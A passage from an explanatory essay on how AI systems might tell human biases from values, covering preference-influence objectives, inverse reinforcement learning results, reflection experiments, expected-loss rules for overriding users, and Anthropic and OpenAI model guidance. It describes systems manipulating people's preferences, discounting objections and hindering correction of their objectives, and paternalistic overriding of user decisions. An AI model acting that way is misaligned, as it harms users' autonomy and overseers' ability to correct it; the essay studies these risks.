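| Final reward | Satisfaction by the preferences they end up with | Permits almost any influence they approve of afterwards |
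| Initial reward | Satisfaction by the preferences they started with | Can lock those preferences in, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts | Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current satisfaction, with no effect on how preferences develop | May permit little except doing nothing |
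| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that no set of preferences the person could come to have would rate worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

All eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. In Bob's case, for example, ParetoUD allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that resolves these problems. Their examples are deliberately simple and show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

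A modest false value can become very harmful if the system can influence the person. In the budget example, suppose the system can strengthen a habit until the false good appears to be worth 1 per unit instead of 0.1. It then leaves every real good at its floor of 1. At a budget of 10,000, the person's true utility falls from 9.2 to 0, while the system's own score rises from about 1,005 to 9,996. A system that used that score to choose its actions would have a strong incentive to strengthen the habit.

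A system could also lead people to abandon values it has dismissed. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them on his own. A system that regarded someone's religious practice or unusual friendship as a mistake could likewise discourage it until the person gave it up, and then treat the person's behaviour as confirmation that it had been a mistake.

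### Which error can people notice and correct?

If people notice an error and undo it quickly, the harm it would cause under extreme optimisation may never occur. People usually notice when they lose something they value. For example, a viewer whose app locks at midnight knows at once that something is stopping them. Users' high ratings of potentially misleading chatbot conversations suggest that a false value is harder to notice. In this respect, dismissing a real value is the safer error.

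Losing a real value is less safe once people complain. As the off-switch result showed, a system that has dismissed a preference may also discount the objection and act without waiting for approval. Adding a false value does not in itself give the system a reason to discount what the person says. In practice, though, a system that gives more weight to behaviour than to words may still ignore someone who says they want less of what they keep choosing.

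Some losses may be permanent. Yudkowsky warns that if human values are destroyed, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This is true only once nobody with any influence still holds the value. People who still miss their friends or their late evenings can ask for them back. Over a longer period, a dismissed value could disappear unnoticed, because people who grew up without it might not know to ask for it. A false value could become just as permanent if the system persuaded people to share it. Carroll and colleagues point out that even retraining the system regularly might not help Bob, who would tell it that he wanted more conspiracy theories.

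The values that make correction possible, including the wish to decide for oneself and the wish to know the truth, need special protection. One answer to the fragility argument is that a system that understood people's desire for control well enough would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could repair its other omissions later. If the system dismissed that desire, people would lose this means of repair. A strong false value could do similar damage, because a system that treats it as real has a reason to stop people from deleting it.

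In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can correct the machine by looking at the state of the world at regular intervals and giving it a new objective, made up of the attributes where extra resources would currently do them the most good. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes remain more worth improving than others, but only if the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or hinder them from changing its objective. If the machine might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

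The people in this model can see the whole state of the world and know exactly what they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work, and those limits matter most for false values. Someone who misses their friends can ask the machine to make time to see them, but someone who has come to enjoy what the machine supplies may see the same world and leave the objective unchanged. When people do notice an error, the outcome depends on whether they can correct the system faster than its influence grows. Critics of the fragility argument regard that as an empirical question that few people have tried to answer.

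## What evidence can separate a bias from a value?

People can correct a system's inferences about their preferences only if they can tell when those inferences are wrong. Behaviour alone fits too many interpretations, so any test must also assume something about how people decide or what they value. When that assumption is false, the test tends to mistake biases for values more often than values for biases, or the reverse.

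### Choices and stated ideals

Economists traditionally infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference. If someone buys apples instead of oranges, the economist infers that they prefer apples. The economist Kirby Nielsen sums this up in Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics* as "I choose what I prefer". The method assumes that people rarely make systematic mistakes. When they do, it attributes values to them that they don't hold, as in the bedtime calculation.

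A person's next actions can help separate a bias from a value. In the rocket example, Armstrong expects a pilot who has made a one-off error to try to undo it on the next turn. An overconfident pilot keeps following the wrong plan, then has to shuffle back and forth to dock. The pilot might enjoy the shuffling, but overconfident pilots sometimes arrive at the right speed by luck, and if they dock without shuffling on those flights, the shuffling was probably a way to correct their mistake. This method is harder to apply to people who know their own weaknesses. A pilot who has learned to compensate for overconfidence might approach very cautiously and then manoeuvre recklessly at the end, and Armstrong does not know how a machine should interpret that.

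A system could also ask people what they want. The midnight viewer might say that they want to be asleep by eleven. This works only if people know what they want and report it, but they may instead describe what they think they ought to want. A system that believes the viewer will treat staying up late as a lapse even if the viewer valued it, so relying on stated ideals tends to make a system mistake values for biases.

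The risk may be greater when people know that a machine will learn from their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) cites studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

### Choices after reflection

A middle course is to show people where their choices conflict with their principles and let them decide which to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

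Participants first considered six standard rules of rational choice. One of these, transitivity, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine their choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that real money could depend on their decision. They also considered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would select C over A. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier studies had used to get people to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

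Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. Accepting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it.

| What participants did about a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
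| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the final decisions are closer to what people want, because people made them with more information. On that assumption, the original choices and the accepted rules were about equally reliable as evidence of what people want. A system that relied on the original choices would have acted on a mistake in 47% of conflicts. A system that enforced the accepted rules would have overridden, in 50% of conflicts, a choice that the person kept.

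Keeping a choice doesn't always mean valuing it. Some participants may have kept choices because they were tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last. People also left 49% of conflicts alone when they had chosen a lottery with worse chances of winning than the alternative. That lottery had no apparent advantage, so they may not have understood the problem.

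The experiment also included the rule that Savage broke and then decided to obey, under which people should ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Participants who had accepted this rule broke it only 22 times. In 12 of those cases they changed their choices, as Savage did. In none did they simply give up the rule, which Infante and colleagues thought Savage could reasonably have done.

Asking people to reflect can also steer them toward choices that fit a bad rule. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a rule called independence, under which someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer a 50% chance of the apple to a 50% chance of the banana. They also tested the opposite rule, designed to be unappealing, which would give that person the chance of the banana. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices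 to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite.

Online participants paid less attention, and random answers would make the two rates more alike. But some people may have deferred to the rule on the screen. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the sensible rule as to give up the rule. Those who scored above average did both about equally often.

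A system that chooses which facts and principles to present could therefore influence the result. It might show the midnight viewer research on lost sleep, or point out that they have had no time to themselves all day. Both could be true and relevant, but they would favour different answers. Reflection would then tend to confirm the system's existing inference, even if it had mistaken a bias for a value or a value for a bias.

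### Looking for signs of a mistake

An analyst can look for signs that a person's original choice was a mistake, instead of asking them to reconsider it. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to look for such signs in people's caution about small gambles, which could be a preference or a mistake.

A typical task offered $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. The certain amount was a dollar below the gamble's average value in half the tasks and a dollar above it in the rest. Someone who cared only about the average would take the certain amount half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time.

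In the first test, participants filled in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities, to show whether they understood the options. In the second, they rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The third used similar tasks without any risk, such as a choice between $14 and 0.5 × $30. One amount is larger, so a tendency to pick the amount that needs no calculation is a mistake. If people make the same kind of choice with and without risk, an analyst might conclude that their caution about gambles is a mistake too.

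| Test | How often people took the certain or simpler amount | What this suggests about caution |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with errors | No sign of a mistake |
| Confidence | 78% at a rating of 50 or more, 43% below 50 | Boldness is the mistake |
| Similar mistakes without risk | 64% | Caution is the mistake |

The three tests give different results, and each has a weakness. The check on understanding missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices in the tasks without risk, so a system that relied on it would mistake some errors for values. People often had low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or the options were nearly equal, not because they thought they had chosen poorly. The similarity between the two settings mostly disappeared among people who realised that the arithmetic tasks involved no risk, so an analyst who used that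 similarity as a test might dismiss a real preference for safety.

Bernheim and colleagues think that if someone knows all the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no facts could prove that person wrong. This fits Bernheim's view of direct judgements.

### Who would want to know?

Armstrong proposes a test based on what people want to know. Before a flight, a machine offers to tell the rocket pilot who speeds up when Wagner is playing what music will be on, perhaps for a small price. A pilot who likes flying fast to Wagner needs this information to plan the flight, while one who speeds up without noticing sees no reason to care about it.

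Suppose there is a 50% chance that Wagner will play, and the pilot has to choose the speed in advance. With Wagner, a fast flight is worth 4 to the pilot and a slow one 1. Without Wagner, a fast flight is worth 1 and a slow one 2. A pilot who doesn't know whether Wagner will play does best to fly fast, for an average of 2.5. A pilot who knows can match the speed to the music, for an average of 3, so the information is worth up to 0.5. If the music makes no difference to what the pilot wants, the information is worth nothing because it cannot improve the plan.

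The test can mistake a bias for a value or a value for a bias. A pilot who knows about the habit and hates it would also pay, in order to bring earplugs. A machine might then wrongly conclude that the pilot values flying fast to Wagner. Armstrong considers asking people to list the tendencies they disown, but they may forget some or describe others wrongly. For example, a pilot might blame opera in general when only Wagner has the effect.

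A pilot who really likes flying fast to Wagner may also refuse to pay to know about the music beforehand. Knowing is worth nothing if the pilot can change speed once the music starts, and the pilot may never have noticed the preference. In either case, the machine would misclassify a real value as a prejudice. Armstrong suggests asking people whether they endorse a tendency that the test has identified as a prejudice, which could identify a preference they had not noticed. But their answer would be a stated ideal and would have the same problems as other stated ideals.

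A system could ask the midnight viewer in the afternoon whether they want to know if a new episode comes out that night. Someone who wants to watch it might say yes so they can take a nap first, while someone who usually drifts into watching might not care. But someone who dreads the temptation would also say yes, so they could leave their phone in another room. What the viewer does with the information is therefore better evidence than whether they want it.

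### Learning the biases

A system that knew a person's biases could allow for them when interpreting the person's choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make a model of people more accurate, which are adding details such as known biases by hand and having the system learn its model of behaviour from data.

A system that knows what type of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer their values better than it could infer those of a perfectly rational person. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* found this, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

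A lapse can narrow down what someone values, as with Evans and colleagues' diners. Suppose sleep is worth 5 to a viewer who plans an early night, and the value of the videos is unknown. A perfectly rational viewer then goes to bed, which shows only that the videos are worth less than 5. A present-biased viewer who counts the videos double at midnight stays up if the videos are worth more than 2.5. If this viewer stays up despite the plan, the videos must be worth between 2.5 and 5. The observer can infer this range only by knowing the size of the bias. An observer who thought the viewer counted the videos triple would put the lower limit at about 1.7.

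Researchers seldom know the bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn it with a neural network that takes in a map and a set of rewards and predicts where a person will go. They tested two algorithms, both of which assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations:

- One algorithm also assumes that researchers know what the person wants in some tasks. It uses those tasks to learn how the person plans, then infers what they want in the others.
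- The other algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people, some with biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, on small grids with rewards in seven squares. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a machine could earn for the person by acting on the inferred values. The method that relied on known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the one that started from an optimal planner averaged 86.4%. With the same kind of network, assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect choice gave 67.0%.

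The network was a bigger limitation. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact calculation earned 98% of the maximum, but the learned planners earned only 86% to 89%. The exact calculation did better than the learned planners for all five biased people who made no random mistakes, even though it ignored their biases. But the exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisier people, earning less than 9% in two cases. All of these people were simulated, and Shah and colleagues point out that real people may have different biases in different tasks.

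Starting from the assumption that people are nearly optimal was essential to the second algorithm, which earned only 2.6% of the maximum without it. Yet dropping the assumption raised the algorithm's accuracy in predicting an optimal person's moves on new maps from 64% to 72%. A designer who compared the two versions by their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

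The algorithm that starts from an optimal planner is likely to mistake biases for values, because it begins by assuming that people choose optimally. The other algorithm relies on people to supply the known rewards, so it can learn their mistaken assumptions. If the researchers assume that everyone wants to be asleep by eleven, the network will learn that staying up is a mistake, and may then treat similar choices in other tasks as mistakes too.

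### How accurate must the model be?

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small mistake does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a very small mistake can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what someone values. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank every policy the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. If a system assumes a slightly wrong discount rate, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference, and for all the common models of choice, including perfect and Boltzmann rationality. A slight mistake about what a person's actions lead to has the same effect.

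A tiny mistake about discounting can outweigh everything else at stake if the delayed rewards are large enough. In an invented example, someone gives tomorrow's rewards 90% of their full weight and is indifferent about making an effort today for a benefit of 10,000 tomorrow. The burden of the effort must therefore be 9,000. An observer who assumes a weight of 91% infers a burden of 9,100. If someone then offers 9,050 today for the same effort, the person would gain 50 by accepting, but the observer expects them to lose 50. If the benefit tomorrow were 100, the observer's estimate would be off by only 1.

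Skalse and Abate note that a wrong value for the rationality parameter α is harmless by their measure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also construct a case where a tiny mistake leads to a large error, but it needs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They then prove that, under certain conditions, the error is limited:

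E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* is the set of numbers that describes the person's true reward function, and θ̃ is the system's estimate. KL measures how far the person's actual behaviour, π\*, is from the behaviour the system assumes, π̃, and is zero when they match. E is an average, and c is a positive constant that measures how much better the best-fitting numbers explain the data than others do. This limit on the error falls in proportion as the model of behaviour improves.

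The main condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly rules out reversals. For example, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, even though it seems natural.

They also tested the result with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The system had to infer where the player was trying to land. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash too early. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players, the inferred landing site became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, and human values are much more complicated.

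The results are compatible because they concern different guarantees. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with enormous delayed rewards. Hong and colleagues cap the size of rewards and assume that a single set of values fits the data best. Their bound on how much a wrong discount rate can change behaviour grows with the largest possible reward, so it gives little reassurance in cases like the effort example.

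Skalse and Abate also measure error differently from Hong and colleagues. Suppose sleep is worth 0.001 more than the videos to one viewer and 0.001 less to another. With α at 1, they stay up on 49.975% and 50.025% of nights, so a tiny change in behaviour would make a system confuse them. Skalse and Abate treat this confusion as the largest possible error because the viewers rank the options in opposite orders, while Hong and colleagues treat it as tiny because the numbers are almost equal. If these are the only two options, either viewer would lose almost nothing by being mistaken for the other. But Skalse and Abate object that a small numerical difference can also hide a serious disagreement about what to do. They add that in most real cases several reward functions fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds.

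Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their negative results. That works only if the person's true reward function is not ruled out too. A designer who rules out too much will dismiss a real value before the system has seen any evidence.

### Changing the questions

Researchers can also try to get people to choose the way a model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short routes in a delivery game, where each move loses a point, each coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Under one common model, people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Under another, they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions. The models predict different choices when one route collects coins while the other heads directly for the destination but has not yet arrived.

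The researchers taught every participant how the game awarded points, then tried three ways of getting people to answer as a particular model assumes. Showing participants the score that a model uses to compare routes brought their answers closer to that model, and so did training them to calculate the score themselves. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers measurably towards the points model, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on how well answers fitted the other model. In a version of the game with random events, one question significantly moved answers towards a different way of comparing routes from the one it was written to encourage.

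In most cases, a system that learned from the adjusted answers inferred the game's rewards more accurately. However, when people were trained to count points, their answers fit the model better but the inferred rewards were less accurate. So a close fit doesn't prove that the system has inferred the rewards correctly.

The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. In the game, the researchers could check the results because they had set the rewards. The participants' own values were not at stake, so the experiment cannot show whether the same methods would suppress a real preference. The midnight viewer might choose the early night if a system asked which evening reflected better decision-making, but choose the videos if it asked which had the better immediate outcome. The answers to each question could be consistent without showing which evening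 the viewer valued more.

Training people to fit a model could also hide the model's faults. Milli and colleagues' robot detected missing features through orders that did not fit its model, such as the request for the walk past a friend's home. If training had taught people to judge walks only by exercise and scenery, they might never have made that request, and the robot would have had no sign that friendship mattered to them.

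## How should a system act when it cannot tell?

A system must act even when its evidence is weak. The feed must either keep playing or stop, even if the system can't tell whether the midnight viewer wants another video. In such cases, a simple rule from decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

Let p be the probability that a disposition is a value. Overriding it costs V if it is a value, and indulging it costs B if it is a bias. A correct choice costs nothing, so the expected losses are:

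Override: pV

Indulge: (1 − p)B

Overriding is better only if pV is less than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + V)

Suppose a viewer stays up for a football final, and a system must decide whether to lock the app. Locking it causes a loss of 9 if the viewer really wants to watch, and leaving it open causes a loss of 1, from missed sleep, if they don't. The system should therefore leave the app open if the probability that the viewer really wants to watch is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. At a probability of 20%, locking the app has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and leaving it open has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

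Some harms reverse the ratio. Someone who trusts investment tips from strangers asks a banking assistant to send their savings to one of those strangers. Holding the transfer overnight causes a loss of 1 if the person has good reason to send it, and sending it causes a loss of 9 if they don't. The threshold is now 0.9, so even at p = 0.85 the assistant should hold the transfer, for an expected loss of 0.85 instead of 1.35. Of every 100 people it delayed at that probability, 85 would have had good reason to send the money, because the rule minimises the total loss rather than the number of people wrongly overruled.

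### What the threshold leaves out

The rule takes V and B as known, but a system has to estimate them. It should use their averages, which can differ greatly from their most likely values. Suppose B is 1, and V, the loss from overriding a real value, is 1 with probability 0.9 and 81 with probability 0.1. The most likely V gives a threshold of 0.5. But the average V is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, so the correct threshold is 0.1. The unlikely severe loss accounts for nine-tenths of the average.

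Mistakes about p and V also tend to occur together. A system that takes someone's religious fast for a bad eating habit will think the fast is unlikely to be a value and that interrupting it would do little harm. Both mistakes push the system towards overriding. V and B can also change with the system's power, as in the budget example, where one kind of false value did far more harm at a larger budget. Behaviour alone cannot reveal V and B, just as it cannot reveal p, because they depend on the person's true values.

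The rule also compares only two actions, but a system usually has others, such as asking a question or pausing between videos. In the football example, suppose a pause causes a loss of 0.2 from annoyance if the viewer wants to watch. If they don't, the average loss is 0.4, because some people carry on anyway. The expected loss from pausing is then 0.2p + 0.4(1 − p), which makes it the best choice over most of the range of p.

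| Probability that the viewer wants to watch | Best of two actions | Best action when a pause is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Lock | Lock |
| 4% to 10% | Lock | Pause |
| 10% to 75% | Leave open | Pause |
| Above 75% | Leave open | Leave open |

### Asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) developed this idea for lawmakers in *Regulation for Conservatives*. They call a measure asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little harm to people who don't. One example is a cooling-off period, when a buyer can cancel a purchase. They hoped such measures would appeal even to people who doubt that biases are common, because the measures would do little harm if those people were right.

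Let q be the share of people who make the mistake, b the benefit to each of them, and c the cost to everyone else. Leaving aside administrative costs and effects on businesses, the measure is worthwhile if

qb > (1 − q)c

Take an invented shopping app with 1,000 users, of whom 200 buy things on impulse and regret it. The designers are considering two measures, with these monthly effects:

| Measure | Gain to each of the 200 | Cost to each of the other 800 | Total | Worthwhile if the share who err is above |
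|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every order for a day | €30 | €2 | +€4,400 | 6% |
| Refuse orders after 10 p.m. | €40 | €25 | −€12,000 | 38% |

The ban helps the impulsive buyers more, but it harms everyone else too much. Designers can also choose the delay without knowing which users are impulsive. They need to know only that more than about 6% of users make the mistake.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that planners lack the knowledge to make such calculations. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they list what a planner would have to know, including people's real preferences, the strength of each bias, how far people already correct for it, how biases interact and how much people differ.

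Each of these could change the calculation in the example. Suppose 50 of the 800 careful users sometimes need an order urgently, and a delay costs them €100 instead of €2. The total cost rises to €6,500, more than the €6,000 gain, and designers who spoke only to typical users would miss this. If half of the impulsive buyers already leave things in the basket overnight, the delay does nothing for them and the gain falls to €3,000. Some of them might also stop doing this once the app imposed its own delay. Someone who buys clothes too readily might be slow to buy things they need, and the delay would make that worse.

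Rizzo and Whitman were writing about governments. Differences between people matter less for a personal AI system, which observes one user for months and can adjust a measure to that user. But months of observation do not reveal the user's real preferences, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. This lack of knowledge isn't a clear argument for leaving things as they are, because an app that ships orders immediately also has a default, which its designers chose without knowing who would benefit.

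### Different standards for amplifying and suppressing

A system can indulge a disposition by leaving a person to act on it or by supplying more of what triggers it. Leaving the app open, for example, does less than queuing ten more videos. Separating the two gives one threshold for leaving the person to act and another for supplying more.

Compared with leaving the person alone, suppose amplifying a disposition gains G if it is a value and loses L if it is a bias. Suppressing it gains S if it is a bias and loses V if it is a value. Then:

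Amplify only if p > L / (L + G)

Suppress only if p < S / (S + V)

With G = 1, L = 4, S = 1 and V = 9, the system should amplify only when the probability is above 0.8 and suppress only when it is below 0.1. If the system thinks there is an even chance that the midnight viewer wants more videos, it should neither play the next one automatically nor lock the app. Courts similarly require stronger evidence for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim because punishing an innocent person is usually worse than awarding money wrongly.

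Amplifying needs strong evidence because a powerful optimiser can push a false value very far and people may not notice. Amplifying can also produce its own evidence, so the system should not count hours of automatic play towards p. Suppressing also needs strong evidence, because it takes a decision away from the person, and a system that has dismissed a value may dismiss the person's complaints as well. Before suppressing anything, the system should have evidence besides its own assessment that the choice is bad, such as a request from the person or a clear factual misunderstanding.

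A system cannot always leave someone alone. A video feed, for example, has to show something first, and every order favours some videos over others. Leaving someone alone can also be the worst option, as when a gambler is about to lose the month's rent. S is then large, and the threshold for suppressing rises with it. The standards therefore cannot be fixed numbers, and a system that overestimates the harm of a disposition will also set too low a standard for suppressing it.

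### Limits that people set for themselves

People can spare the system this judgement by deciding in advance which of their impulses count as mistakes. Economists call an arrangement that makes it harder or more expensive to abandon one's plan a commitment device. The smokers who tore up dollar bills used one, as did the participants in the digital self-control trial who set limits on their apps. If the midnight viewer asks for a lock at eleven, the system doesn't have to infer that late viewing is a bias, because the viewer has supplied the normative assumption.

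A strict limit also blocks good exceptions. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos studied someone who is tempted to spend but will learn only later how much they need the money. They proved that the best rule for such a person always requires a minimum amount of saving, and under some conditions requires nothing else. The person can still respond to ordinary needs and gives up only the largest splurges. A viewer might likewise allow themselves two late nights a week without having to justify them.

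Commitment devices do little for people who don't foresee their lapses, since they see no need for a limit. A limit also isn't always a reliable guide to what someone values. People can set one out of guilt or under pressure from others, as when gay patients asked doctors to remove desires that society punished. A viewer who sets a late-night lock at noon may also undervalue an hour of rest that they would enjoy at midnight. The limit is better evidence if they keep renewing it after living with it for a few months, at times when they are neither tempted nor ashamed.

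### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its chatbot, Claude, and is used in training. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

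These aims can conflict, and Anthropic often resolves the conflict by considering what the person would think on reflection. Claude may encourage reliance on itself only if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to.

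Anthropic tells Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom so that it does not impose one idea of a good life. Anthropic says people often see flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these are normative assumptions that a developer has written down. They are most useful when people agree on what they cover. They help less with the midnight viewer, because the system does not know whether the habit is an unhealthy pattern.

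On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced changes to the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI organised the new version around five values, including human agency. Models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

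*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from OpenAI on the two errors. OpenAI warns that a model which aims only for immediate approval is of little use in situations nobody anticipated, but that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

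This guidance can conflict with the expected-loss rule. A model following that rule might refuse to send the email if it was 95% sure the user would regret it. Under OpenAI's guidance, it would raise its concern and leave the decision to the user, however confident it was.

OpenAI also asks for more evidence before a model reinforces some of a user's leanings. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still hear both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they have asked for a partisan account. The model should not infer that someone wants a slanted answer just because it thinks they would like to hear one. When it does rely on an inference, the user should be able to see and correct it. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping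 someone compare job offers may assume that they still care about predictable hours, which they mentioned earlier, but it has to show them the assumption.

In another example, a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask the user once to confirm, then order the cake if they do. If the user mentions the earlier instruction and asks for an exception, the model should order the cake without asking. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should also order those without asking, because the instruction was never meant to cover them.

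In this example, OpenAI's rule lets a later instruction replace an earlier one from the same person, so people who change their minds aren't bound by their old instructions. But a single question may do little to stop someone who is already craving the cake and only has to answer yes. thezvi accepts the rule as a valid option but thinks people should also be able to set limits that take considerable effort to undo.

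Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, often gave in to simulated caregivers who kept asking for inferior treatment.

### Two proposals for systems that change people

"What the person would endorse on reflection" is a less reliable standard if the system can influence that reflection. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that people's preferences are layered, change over time and form partly through interaction with technology. They want a system to improve a person's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, but only within certain constraints on how it changes the person.

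One constraint, epistemic integrity, concerns the factual beliefs that shape what people want:

E[ε(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ε(bₜ)

Here bₜ is one of those beliefs at time t, ε measures how far it departs from the evidence, and E is the expected value. On average, the system must not make the person's factual errors worse. It may help correct them where the evidence is reliable. The constraint does not apply to moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution wherever the facts are uncertain.

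A system can follow this constraint without deciding whether a disposition is a value or a bias. If the midnight viewer believes that six hours of sleep will leave them as alert as eight, the system can correct that belief and leave the choice to them. But the system could probably satisfy the constraint and still steer the viewer, by correcting only the mistakes that favour staying up. The viewer's beliefs would become more accurate, but their decision would still reflect the system's choice of which mistakes to correct.

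The less confident a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that keep the person's options open over actions that commit them to its best guess. For example, a pause keeps more options open than a lock or an endless queue of videos.

Kanwal and Tran would also limit how far and how fast a system can move people's preferences away from a baseline, such as how those preferences would have developed with minimal intervention. They concede that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, because the person may already be on a harmful path and protecting their agency may require stepping in. Whoever decides which other cases are like addiction will face the original question of which dispositions are biases. The proposal is a theoretical sketch that leaves open how to measure influence and how much to allow.

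In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask developers to build AI that actively supports human flourishing. They recognise that this could become paternalistic if a system hides its assumptions about the good life or nudges everyone towards a narrow set of values. Their answer depends on who has the authority to set the goals. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people choose to let a system steer their present actions towards goals they hold more deeply, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. People who want a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

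Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to keep this authority, with many centres of oversight instead of one institution. It is hard to say what should happen when an individual and their community disagree, for instance over a young adult's wish to leave a strict religious group. It is also unclear how long consent should last, or how much it should count if the system suggested the goal.

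### A personal agent that can spend money

Suppose Ana gives an AI agent a payment card and permission to buy what she asks for. She often orders clothes late in the evening. She has told the agent that she regrets seven of her last ten late orders, and she still wears the other three. Tonight she asks for a jacket.

Given this record, the agent might put the probability that she really wants the jacket at 0.3. Suppose an order she regrets does her 30 units of harm, in lost money and annoyance. Refusing an order she wants does 40, because the jacket may sell out and the agent has overruled her. The threshold for buying is 30/(30 + 40), or about 0.43, so if the agent could only buy or refuse, it should refuse.

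The system could also ask whether she wants to wait until morning. Suppose the question makes her worse off by 2 if she wants the jacket, and prevents half of the orders she would regret.

| Action | Loss if she wants it | Loss if she will regret it | Expected loss at p = 0.3 | Expected loss at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 40 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
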